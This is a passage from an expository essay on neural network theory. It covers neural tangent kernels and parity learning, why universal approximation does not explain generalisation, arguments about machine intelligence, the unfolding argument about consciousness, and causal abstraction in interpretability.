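where the entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the output's gradients at examples i and j. If K stays constant and its smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, the length of r shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). It falls by a factor of 100 in a time of at most 4.6/λ.

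K normally changes as the parameters change, but it stays almost constant when the network is wide. Suppose a network has N hidden units and multiplies each one's contribution to the output by 1/√N. To change the output by 1, the parameter vector must move a distance of about 1. If that movement is spread over all the units, each unit's parameters move about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. Such small movements hardly affect K. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced this analysis in 2018 and called K the neural tangent kernel.

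The proofs assume random initial parameters with this kind of scaling, small steps, and training inputs that differ enough for λ to be positive. They also require very wide networks. In an early theorem by Simon Du and colleagues, the required number of units grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, which gives 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 examples, before any constants. Chi objects that relying on infinite or extreme width limits what such theories can explain about networks of moderate size.

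Another limitation is that the units barely change during training, so the network acts like a fixed list of features with adjustable weights. Zhao points out that a theorem of this kind may explain convergence without explaining how networks learn features. Barak and colleagues give a lower bound on the resources needed to learn parity with fixed features. Suppose 10 of 100 bits are relevant, and the same features must work for every possible choice of those 10. To get a hinge loss (a standard loss for classification) at least a tenth below that of a network that always outputs 0, the number of features times the squared length of the weight vector must be at least 170 billion, for features scaled to length at most 1. Yet ten ReLU units can compute any one of these parities exactly.

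Other theories let the units change during training, but also require strong assumptions. Mean-field theory describes how the distribution of parameters changes in extremely wide networks with one hidden layer. Chi notes that gradient descent studies covering both optimisation and approximation have so far been limited to one hidden layer and target functions of one variable.

### Networks that can imitate any efficient learner

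Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved a much more general positive result in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). If any algorithm can learn a class of targets, such as parities, from samples in polynomial time, then so can a network of polynomial size trained by stochastic gradient descent. Training takes a polynomial number of steps and starts from parameters that a program can compute in polynomial time.

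The theorem holds because the initial parameters can encode the efficient algorithm as a circuit. Training steps store information about the examples in the weights, and the circuit operates on this information. For parity, the network can in effect carry out Gaussian elimination.

This is consistent with the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs. The slope for a single example, (p(x) − h(x)) g(x), can reveal the input and its label. Slightly more than d examples usually determine the subset, but averaging over all inputs hides almost all of this information. Abbe and Sandon proved that full-batch gradient descent with a little noise cannot learn parities in polynomial time, whatever the initial parameters.

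The theorem shows that stochastic gradient descent is not an obstacle in principle. It has little bearing on ordinary training, because random initial parameters do not contain a program for Gaussian elimination. The construction moves the difficulty into the designer's choice of initial parameters, much as the activation function that contains a close copy of every continuous function moves it into the choice of activation function.

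### Why hard targets do not predict failure on typical ones

The hardness results for gradient descent show that it fails on some targets in a large class, or on most targets in a special class such as random parities. They do not show how often such targets occur in practice. Parity is unusual because a network that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than chance. When the target is the majority of three bits, a network that copies one of them is right on 75 per cent of inputs, so gradient descent can make progress by using even one bit.

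Changing the input distribution can also make parity easier to learn. Suppose each input has 1,000 bits with values 1 and −1, and the label is the product of three of them. If both values are equally likely, no single bit correlates with the label. But if each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the covariance with the label is 0.0384 for each relevant bit and 0 for every other bit. With 20,000 examples, the estimated covariance of a relevant bit is typically more than five standard errors from zero, so estimating the covariances is enough to identify the right subset of three among 166 million.

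*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for some input distributions, a gradient method that trains one layer at a time learns functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. These targets differ from parity in a property the paper calls local correlation, which roughly means that the intermediate results of the computation correlate with the final answer. The paper leaves open which properties of real tasks make them learnable, but it argues that any adequate explanation must depend on the target, since an explanation that applied to every target a network can express would also predict success on parity.

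## Whether the theorem explains what trained networks do

Gradient descent fails on some targets, but networks trained on photographs, speech and text often work well. In 1989 Hornik and colleagues attributed the successes of the time to the networks' "general universal approximation capabilities" and concluded that these successes were "not just flukes" produced by selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. In the same paper, however, they wrote that Kolmogorov's theorem "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications".

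### Two inferences from 1989

Their inference about success runs as follows:

1. Networks have succeeded in a wide variety of applications.
2. With enough hidden units, networks can approximate practically any function.
3. Therefore the successes reflect this general ability and are not flukes.

The conclusion needs a further premise, either that universal methods tend to succeed or that other methods tend to fail. It is doubtful that universal methods tend to succeed, because a family of networks can contain an excellent approximation that training never finds, as with parity. It is also doubtful that other methods tend to fail. An engineer trains a network with a fixed number of units, and for the usual activation functions the networks of one fixed size are not universal. Each success in the 1980s therefore came from a family that was not universal and only had to contain a good approximation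 to one target.

Hornik and colleagues rejected Kolmogorov's theorem as an explanation because it describes networks that nobody used. Their own theorem has the advantage of describing networks that engineers did use. But it has no premise about training or data, so it applies equally to a trained network that works and to one that doesn't.

They also drew an inference about failure:

1. If the input determines the output, some large enough network approximates the target.
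2. A trained network has failed.
3. Therefore it had too few units, or the learning was inadequate, or the input does not determine the output.

This argument is valid as long as the theorem's other conditions hold, and it rules out one possible cause of failure, that networks of this kind cannot do the task at any size. It helps little with diagnosis beyond that, because "inadequate learning" covers so many different failures. It also doesn't explain success. A large enough network succeeds if the learning is adequate, but adequate learning just means that training found suitable parameters.

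### Other methods are universal too

Polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that piecewise linear functions are too. Sums of sines and cosines are also dense, and in 1988 Ronald Gallant and Halbert White proved universality for one kind of network by showing that it contains Fourier series as a special case.

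Many kernel methods are also universal. A kernel method compares a new input with each training example and predicts a weighted sum of the similarities. If similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve, such sums can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

These methods do not perform about equally well, so universality does not explain their success. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) compared several of them on CIFAR-10, a task of sorting small photographs into ten classes. A kernel method working directly on the pixels classified 54 per cent of new photographs correctly. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units, the kind that the 1989 theorems cover, classified 50.5 per cent correctly. Inception, a network designed for images, reached 85.8 per cent. Giving the kernel method the outputs of 32,000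 random image filters instead of raw pixels raised its accuracy to 83 per cent. The large differences came from how each method represents an image.

### Real labels and random labels

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks twice on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The first time they used the real labels. The second time they gave every photograph a random label, so there was nothing to learn about new photographs. They changed neither the architecture nor the optimiser's settings. These are the accuracies in per cent, without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

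| Network | Parameters | Training, real labels | Test, real labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

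Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. Inception therefore fitted both samples perfectly but generalised only from the real labels. The network's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary data, was the same in both runs, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

The result also undercuts the standard explanation of generalisation. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees that training error and test error will be close when a class of functions has small capacity relative to the number of examples. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is the average agreement between random labels and the best-fitting function in the class, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 for networks that fit random labels perfectly, so the theory's bound on the gap between training and test error is too loose to be informative.

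The random-label experiment rules out one possible defence of the classical explanation, that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can compute. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, if training could reach only a simple class, the training error on the random labels would have been high.

The exact-fit theorem of Hornik and colleagues had already implied that a network could fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also construct a ReLU network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs. For their cropped CIFAR-10 photographs, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. Surprisingly, ordinary training found weights that fit the random labels, and it took only a small constant factor longer than with real labels. Ease of training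 therefore doesn't explain generalisation either.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels and got 0.11 per cent of new photographs right. When trained on real labels, it got 59.8 per cent of new photographs right without measures against overfitting and 77.8 per cent with them. The measures helped, but the network did far better than chance without them.

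### What the theorem does explain

Limited expressivity can fully explain why a network fails at a task. A threshold network without a hidden layer outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It also needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both, so no amount of data or training can make this network compute exclusive-or.

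Minsky and Papert's book left open whether networks with hidden layers had a similar limit, and it was reasonable to suspect that they did. The universal approximation theorem removed this reason for expecting them to fail, which was an important result in 1989.

Philosophers distinguish between explaining how something was possible and explaining why it happened. William Dray introduced the distinction in 1957 using the example of a baseball fielder who catches a ball twenty feet above the ground. Radio listeners cannot understand how anyone could do that until they learn that there was a ladder leading to the scorekeeper's platform. The ladder explains how the catch was possible, but not why the fielder reached the ball in time or held on to it. The universal approximation theorem also explains how something is possible. As Zhao puts it, approximation theory describes what networks can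 represent "before training is considered".

Even this explanation is incomplete, because the theorem puts no limit on the network's size. Lin and colleagues note that an arbitrary yes-or-no function of more than 260 input bits takes more bits to specify than there are atoms in the universe. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network of practical size can recognise cats.

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, ask instead how a network with more parameters than examples can generalise, and they argue that any answer must account for the structure of the data.

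### Structure in the data

Lin and colleagues argue that the functions people care about are a tiny and unusually simple subset of all possible functions. Let H(x) be minus the logarithm of the probability of an image x among images of cats, with a similar function for every other label. By Bayes's theorem, these functions and the frequency of each label determine the probability that a given image shows a cat. A standard output layer can calculate that probability, so the rest of the network only has to compute the functions H.

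In physics, H is often a polynomial of low degree, and networks handle these cheaply because four units can multiply two numbers. Take a smooth σ with a nonzero second derivative at 0. For small u and v,

[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / 4σ″(0) ≈ uv,

because the constant and first-order terms cancel. Scaling the inputs down and the output up makes the approximation as accurate as desired.

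Locality and symmetry reduce the size much further. A general quadratic function of a million pixels has about 500 billion coefficients. If only neighbouring pixels interact, about four million remain. If the same rule applies everywhere in the image, five numbers determine the function: a constant, a coefficient for single pixels, one for their squares, and one each for horizontal and vertical neighbours.

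Batterman and Woodward doubt that this explains image recognition. The functions that separate dogs from cats may not be simple, and Lin and colleagues draw their examples mainly from physics. Batterman and Woodward point instead to statistical regularities in photographs. Nearby pixels usually have similar brightness, with sharp changes at the edges of objects, and the statistics are much the same at every resolution. Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek found this in photographs of a New Jersey park in the 1990s, and later researchers found similar regularities in the collections used to train networks. Tabular data lack these features, and networks often do worse on them than methods based on decision trees.

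The random-label experiment limits this explanation too. Both runs used the same photographs and differed only in how the labels related to them, so the photographs' statistics alone cannot account for the difference in results. An explanation based on data therefore needs evidence that photographs of dogs differ from photographs of cats in ways that networks detect. Batterman and Woodward cite some. Maria Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on artificial copies of CIFAR-10 that matched the original's averages and pairwise correlations, and then on copies that matched progressively more complex correlations. The results suggest that networks learn the simple statistics of each class before the complex ones.

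### The bias of gradient descent

When many parameter settings fit the sample, the training method determines which one we get. For example, suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the label 5. The weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both fit, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1 and 5. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a multiple of (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits.

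Zhang and colleagues found that the smallest-norm fit can generalise well. A kernel method that chose this fit misclassified only 1.2 per cent of new handwritten digits, with no other protection against overfitting. But a smaller norm did not predict better accuracy when they changed the inputs. Applying a wavelet transform to the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but reduced the error to 0.6 per cent.

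Many researchers describe the preference for smooth or small-norm functions as Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theory behind this claim is about classes of functions. It proves that a class with low capacity gives a small gap between training and test error, whether or not its members are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, which also depends on how one describes it. For example, the functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, but as a class they have infinite capacity. Preferring small-norm functions is therefore a substantive assumption about the data, and calling it simplicity does not justify it.

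Gradient descent had the same bias in both runs of the random-label experiment. With random labels, even the smallest-norm function that fits them has to vary wildly. The bias helps only when the true labels follow the kind of function it favours, so neither this explanation nor the one based on data is enough on its own.

### Small networks inside large ones

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (October 2026) remove the training method's bias from the problem. They consider a ReLU network with width W, depth D and parameters between −M and M. They choose uniformly at random from all parameter settings whose outputs are within τ of every label in the sample, and call this the "dumbest possible" learning rule.

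Their main theorem assumes that a smaller network, with width w and depth d, is within τ/2 of the target at every possible input. Then, with high probability, the randomly chosen large network is off by more than τ on at most a fraction of new inputs of order

wdWD/n,

where n is the number of examples. This leaves out logarithms and a constant that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million parameters. Classical bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

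The proof compares two volumes in the space of all parameter settings:

1. Take any setting that is wrong on at least a fraction t of inputs. The probability that it fits n random examples is at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). On average, bad settings that fit the sample therefore occupy at most a fraction e^(−tn) of the space.
2. The small network yields many settings of the large one that also fit. In each layer, we copy the small network into 10 of the 1,000 units. We switch off the other 990 with strongly negative biases and almost no input from the copied units. The weights leading out of the switched-off units multiply zeros, so they can take any value. Of the million weights between two layers, 990,000 are free and only 10,000 are restricted.
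3. Each restricted parameter can still vary a little, because small changes barely affect the output. If each restriction shrinks the volume by at most a factor q, and there are k restrictions, these settings occupy at least a fraction q^(−k) of the space.
4. Among all settings that fit, the bad ones therefore make up at most about qᵏe^(−tn). This is tiny once tn is well above k log q. Since k is roughly wWD and log q grows at most in proportion to d, apart from logarithms, the bound follows.

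Here an existence result helps explain generalisation. The proof requires only that a small accurate network exists, not that anyone can find it. But the network's size matters, and the universal approximation theorem doesn't limit it. Madhow and Wang combine their theorem with size bounds for smooth functions to get an average error of order n^(−β/(β+2p)) for n examples, p inputs and smoothness β (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 with ten inputs takes a million examples if β = 10, but 10⁴² if β = 1.

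Unlike capacity, this explanation distinguishes real labels from random ones. A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to store about 166,000 bits, so it cannot be very small. A much smaller accurate network may exist for the real labels, but the theorem assumes this without proving it.

The guarantee is weak when some labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of them are corrupted, Madhow and Wang's bound on the error rate is of order Wε, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With a width of 1,000 and 1 per cent of labels corrupted, Wε is 10, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also limits only how often the network is wrong, not by how much, so its output could still have a tall, narrow spike between examples.

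Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic, since nobody can feasibly sample from all the parameter settings that fit the training data. For example, a small network can compute any parity function, so with enough examples nearly all large networks that fit would also be right on new inputs, but gradient descent does not find one. The theorem could therefore explain why networks that fit tend to generalise, but not why training finds one. It is a separate question whether trained networks resemble randomly chosen ones. As evidence that they do, Madhow and Wang note that networks generalise under many different optimisers and loss functions.

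### Intelligence as an input-output function

Some people use the universal approximation theorem to argue that machines can be intelligent. They reason that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, and that a large enough network can approximate any such function, so a network can behave intelligently. Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections: the theorem does not show that training finds the parameters, it covers only fixed functions on compact sets, and it presupposes that the target is a stable function.

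Landgrebe and Smith's first objection is correct, but the argument concludes only that a suitable network exists, and they accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". Their second objection is weaker because, as with the camera, a machine's possible inputs form a finite set.

The third objection is that people answer the same question differently on different days, so there seems to be no single function to approximate. Part of the difference comes from what has happened in between, and we can include that history in the input. If chance also plays a part, the target can be the probability of each possible answer, which is again a function of the input. Language models already output a probability for every possible next token. If several answers are equally good, a network only has to approximate one function that always gives a good answer.

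Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour has no such stable function because it is non-ergodic. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. They give an example from the economist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting amount. But a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round and ends up with about half a per cent of what they started with.

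This gamble is non-ergodic, but its rule never changes. The current wealth determines the two possible next values and their probabilities, and a very small network can compute them. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to complex systems, which they think lack recurring patterns. But a lack of recurring patterns doesn't follow from non-ergodicity.

Non-ergodicity does not prevent learning either. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, then tosses it forever. The average over many runs is half heads, but no single run has that average, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner who has seen several runs can still predict every toss after the first, though one who has seen only a single run may never find out about the other coin. The difficulty is whether the training data cover the cases that matter,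 which was the first objection.

### The claim that general intelligence is impossible

The universal approximation theorem does not show that training can produce general intelligence, but that doesn't mean nothing can. Landgrebe and Smith make the much stronger claim that no machine will ever have it. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its environment. Their argument doesn't depend on the theorem, and refuting the input-output argument doesn't support theirs.

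Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair on which the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Several models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests the solutions were in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test with less exposed problems, leading models scored only about 23 per cent when it came out, partly because the problems were harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't show the ability is missing, and so don't prove their own claim.

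They make one testable prediction, that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and those proofs cannot have been in the training material because nobody had written them. The systems also often completed new software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the prediction means only that machines combine familiar steps in new ways, it is also true of human mathematicians and is not evidence of a limit.

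These results don't refute the claim that general intelligence is impossible for machines, because a machine could do all this and still fall short of people in other ways. But they count heavily against the argument for that claim, which implies that systems trained on past data should fail in unfamiliar cases like these. The results are not evidence that universal approximation explains the systems' success, since the theorem would still be true if all of them had failed.

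## What equal outputs show about internal mechanism

The universal approximation theorem concerns the function a network computes, not its mechanism, meaning the internal steps that turn inputs into outputs. Networks with different mechanisms can compute the same function. For example, one small threshold network computes exclusive-or with a unit for "at least one input is 1" and a unit for "both inputs are 1", and subtracts the second from the first. Another has a unit for "only x₁ is 1" and a unit for "only x₂ is 1", and adds them.

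| Input | At least one | Both | First output | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart, but intervening on a hidden unit can. If we give both networks the input (1, 1) and force the second hidden unit in each to 0, the first network's output changes to 1 and the other's stays at 0.

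### Replacing loops with layers

The networks in the earlier sections were nearly all feedforward, meaning that signals only travel from one layer to the next. In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so a unit's output can affect its own later input. If a recurrent network runs for a fixed number of steps, we can unfold it into a feedforward network with the same outputs by making one copy of every unit for each step and connecting the copies for each step to those for the next.

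For example, a recurrent network can track the parity of a stream of bits by storing a bit that starts at 0 and flipping it whenever a 1 arrives. Unfolding the network for three steps gives a chain of three exclusive-or stages. The first combines the starting value with the first bit, and each later stage combines the previous result with the next bit.

Unfolding is exact, whereas the universal approximation theorem would give only an approximation on a compact set. But unfolding works only up to the chosen number of steps. A chain with 100 stages holds 100 bits, so after 101 bits it has lost the first and gives the wrong answer whenever that bit was 1. Unfolding can also take an enormous number of units. If we treat the brain's 86 billion neurons as units that update every millisecond, unfolding one hour of activity takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ units.

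These equivalents matter for theories that tie consciousness to recurrence. The best known is Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies the amount of consciousness with a quantity called integrated information, or φ. Roughly, φ measures how much cutting a system at its weakest link changes its pattern of causes and effects. In a feedforward network nothing flows back across the cut, so φ is 0, and according to the theory the network has no experience, whatever it does.

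Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, cited Hornik and colleagues for the claim that a feedforward network can approximate the behaviour of any network with feedback, as long as the computation has a time limit. They argued that a feedforward system that copied a human brain's behaviour could therefore pass any conversational test and still experience nothing. They concluded that, for machines at least, one has to examine the internal circuitry. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a presentation of the theory from the same year, describes two systems that give the same outputs over at least four time steps. One is recurrent and has φ above 0 in every state. The other is feedforward and produces those outputs by passing each element's state along a chain of extra elements.

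### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, started from the same equivalence and drew the opposite conclusion. Their target is every theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, which they call causal structure theories. Besides integrated information theory, these include Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. The argument has four premises:

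1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these rest on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For every recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

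Suppose surgeons replaced the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that produced the same outgoing nerve signals from the same incoming ones. The person would describe music and rain exactly as before. A causal structure theorist could accept that the person still hears, which would make the theory false, or insist that the person's hearing has changed or disappeared, although no report could show it. Doerig and colleagues regard the second answer as outside science.

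The second premise holds up well. It draws on the result by Hornik and colleagues for feedforward networks. The time limit barely weakens the premise because every experiment ends. Approximation barely weakens it either, since reports consist of words and button presses, and a small enough error need not change which button someone presses.

Doerig and colleagues also describe how to raise φ without changing a network's function. They insert a high-φ device that computes some function g, then add a feedforward network that cancels its effect by computing the inverse of g. This works only if g is injective, which they note is true of at least some such devices.

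"The Unfolding Argument" (Doerig et al., 2019) concedes that feedforward networks usually need far more neurons than the recurrent networks they match, and holds that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull. It also concedes that φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, may be a good practical marker of wakefulness in people.

Size does not always distinguish the two kinds, however. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) presents two electronic circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Both use three bits of memory and pass through eight states. One has feedback between the bits and a φ above 0, while the other has only one-way influence between bits and a φ of 0. An ordinary binary counter has this one-way structure. The lowest bit flips with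 every coin, the middle bit flips when the lowest is 1, and the highest flips when both of the others are 1. Because each bit stores its own value, the counter can run forever without a growing chain of copies.

Hanson and Walker argue that the verdict on integrated information theory depends on what counts as evidence of experience. If the evidence is the abstract sequence of states, the theory is already false, because it makes different predictions about the two tollbooths even though they provide the same evidence. If the evidence includes how the bits encode those states, the theory can never be wrong, because the evidence and the prediction come from the same description.

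### Does the argument rule out too much?

In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) object that the same reasoning would rule out theories that Doerig and colleagues want to keep. Functionalist theories identify a mental state by its role in the process that produces behaviour, including its relations to other internal states. But different processes can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot, Blockhead, that finds its replies in a vast lookup table and answers every question as a person would. If only input-output behaviour counts as evidence, no experiment can support a theory on which the person thinks and Blockhead doesn't.

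Doerig and colleagues had tried to exempt functionalist theories. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, and Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward network that does this. But broadcasting is also internal to a system. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, asks what behaviour would show that a lookup table contains a global workspace. Nobody has a method for answering that, so the exemption seems justified only for theories that depend on behaviour alone.

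Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, defends a class of theories that comes close to this. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel had extended the unfolding argument to a much wider range of theories, again citing Hornik and colleagues for the existence of equivalent networks. Ganesh replies that the argument does not apply to a theory whose predictions depend only on abstract functional states, such as "five coins received", and not on how a machine encodes them. Such a theory would make the same prediction for any two networks with the same input-output relation. This is correct if "functional states" means the states of the smallest abstract machine with that behaviour, because the behaviour determines that machine. But such a theory also has to treat Blockhead and the person alike.

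Other replies challenge what counts as evidence in the argument. Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory, objects that the argument ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against what they experience, which a system without experience cannot do. Usher and colleagues would combine behaviour, brain measurements and first-person evidence, and test theories on people before applying them to very different systems.

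Herzog, Schurger and Doerig defended their original argument in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022). They argue that if the theory is right, experience can change completely without any change in what people report. Nobody could then trust the reports from which the theory takes its axioms.

That reply seems too strong. A recording of a thermometer's readings would show the same numbers in a colder room, and this is no reason to distrust the thermometer. Similarly, the existence of systems whose reports don't track experience doesn't show that our reports don't track ours. But we can check a thermometer against other instruments, and nobody has an independent measure of someone else's experience. The dispute is therefore about the first, third and fourth premises, and approximation theorems have no bearing on those. *Time consciousness*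 raises a separate concern, that the argument treats time as a series of discrete moments, with an input at one and an output at another.

### Two networks with exactly the same outputs

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an exact example of this problem in networks with random noise. They compared a recurrent network of four noisy parity units with a feedforward chain. If an experimenter feeds an input to one unit and reads the output two updates later, the output probabilities are the same in both networks for every input, but φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and 0 in the chain. They also proved that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart with the same output probabilities at that delay.

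Each trial of an experiment multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the result. Here the two networks assign the same probability to every output, so the ratio is always 1 and the odds stay the same however many trials are run.

Recording from the interior units quickly shows which mechanism is present, because the units behave differently under each one an update after the input. With a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a typical trial recording one unit multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so the odds reach 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units multiplies the odds by about 2.1 in a typical trial and reaches 20 to 1 in about four trials.

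Partial recordings can leave a network's φ largely undetermined. In one four-unit network with a single unrecorded unit, the same one-step recordings were compatible with every value of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, and the largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits. More recordings of the same kind would not have narrowed the range.

Even with full access, establishing that φ exceeds a threshold can take many trials, because φ sometimes jumps. φ is the total damage done by the cut that does the least damage per connection. A tiny change in the network can change which cut that is, and in one example φ fell from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. Near such a jump, the number of trials needed grows as the inverse square of the distance to the jump, so halving the distance quadruples the number of trials.

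None of this refutes the unfolding argument, whose third premise makes an exception for internal measurements. The recordings show which network has the higher φ, but not whether φ is related to experience, and He and colleagues take no position on that.

### Equal accuracy in trained networks

He and colleagues found the same gap in networks that nobody had designed to match. They used interchange interventions, in which they ran a network on one input, replaced the values of some internal components with the values those components take on a second input, and checked whether the output changed to the correct one for the second input. If it does, those components carry the relevant information.

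Thirty recurrent networks trained to track parity all reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the number of hidden units needed to carry the parity differed from one network to another. In one network, it fell from four to three during training while accuracy stayed the same. The pattern was similar in ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. On one task, the smallest sufficient set found was a single attention head in one run and five heads in another, with accuracies of 99 and 97 per cent respectively.

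Claims like these can be tested, but small experiments can mislead. When a false claim was close to the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38 per cent of the time. By collecting data until the evidence was strong enough, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about such components in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

These interventions swap whole units or heads. But a network may spread a piece of information across many units, so researchers often describe its internal state in new coordinates first. Causal abstraction is a framework for doing this, in which an algorithm is a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same output as making the corresponding change in the network.

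An alignment map determines which changes correspond. It is a reversible function that turns the list of numbers in a layer into another list of the same length, in which particular positions stand for particular variables of the algorithm. A test then has these steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply the alignment map to both hidden states.
2. Copy the positions that stand for one variable from the second list into the first.
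3. Apply the map in reverse and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

Suppose a network should answer "yes" when two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched, and "no" otherwise. The input (A, A, B, C) has a matched left pair and an unmatched right pair, so the answer is "no". An algorithm might first calculate whether the left pair matches. If we replace that variable with its value for (D, E, F, F), whose left pair doesn't match, both pairs count as unmatched and the answer becomes "yes". The network's output should change in the same way. The share of swaps for which it does is the interchange intervention accuracy.

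Most researchers use only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, because they expect networks to store information along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task, provided that:

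- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer is injective on the inputs, as the layers of a transformer are with probability one when training starts.
- From every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for some hidden state.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable a place in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
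- The network gives the right answer on every input.

These conditions apply to swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, which are the swaps that researchers make in practice.

### How the map does the work

The alignment map in the proof works like a lookup table. For a layer with two units and an algorithm with one variable, the possible hidden states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The map turns state 7 into (7, 7) and state 12 into (12, 12). Because the layer is injective, each position alone identifies the whole input. The first position stands for the algorithm's variable, and the input determines that variable's value.

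Swapping the first position gives (12, 7), which no input produces. This pair determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. Suppose the answer is "yes". The rest of the network gives "yes" for uncountably many hidden states, and only countably many of them are in use. So the proof defines the reverse map to send (12, 7) to an unused one, and the network then outputs "yes". Doing this for every possible swap, layer by layer, gives perfect accuracy.

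The network only keeps different inputs apart and has some hidden state for each answer. The algorithm's answers are in the map, which would have different entries for a different algorithm.

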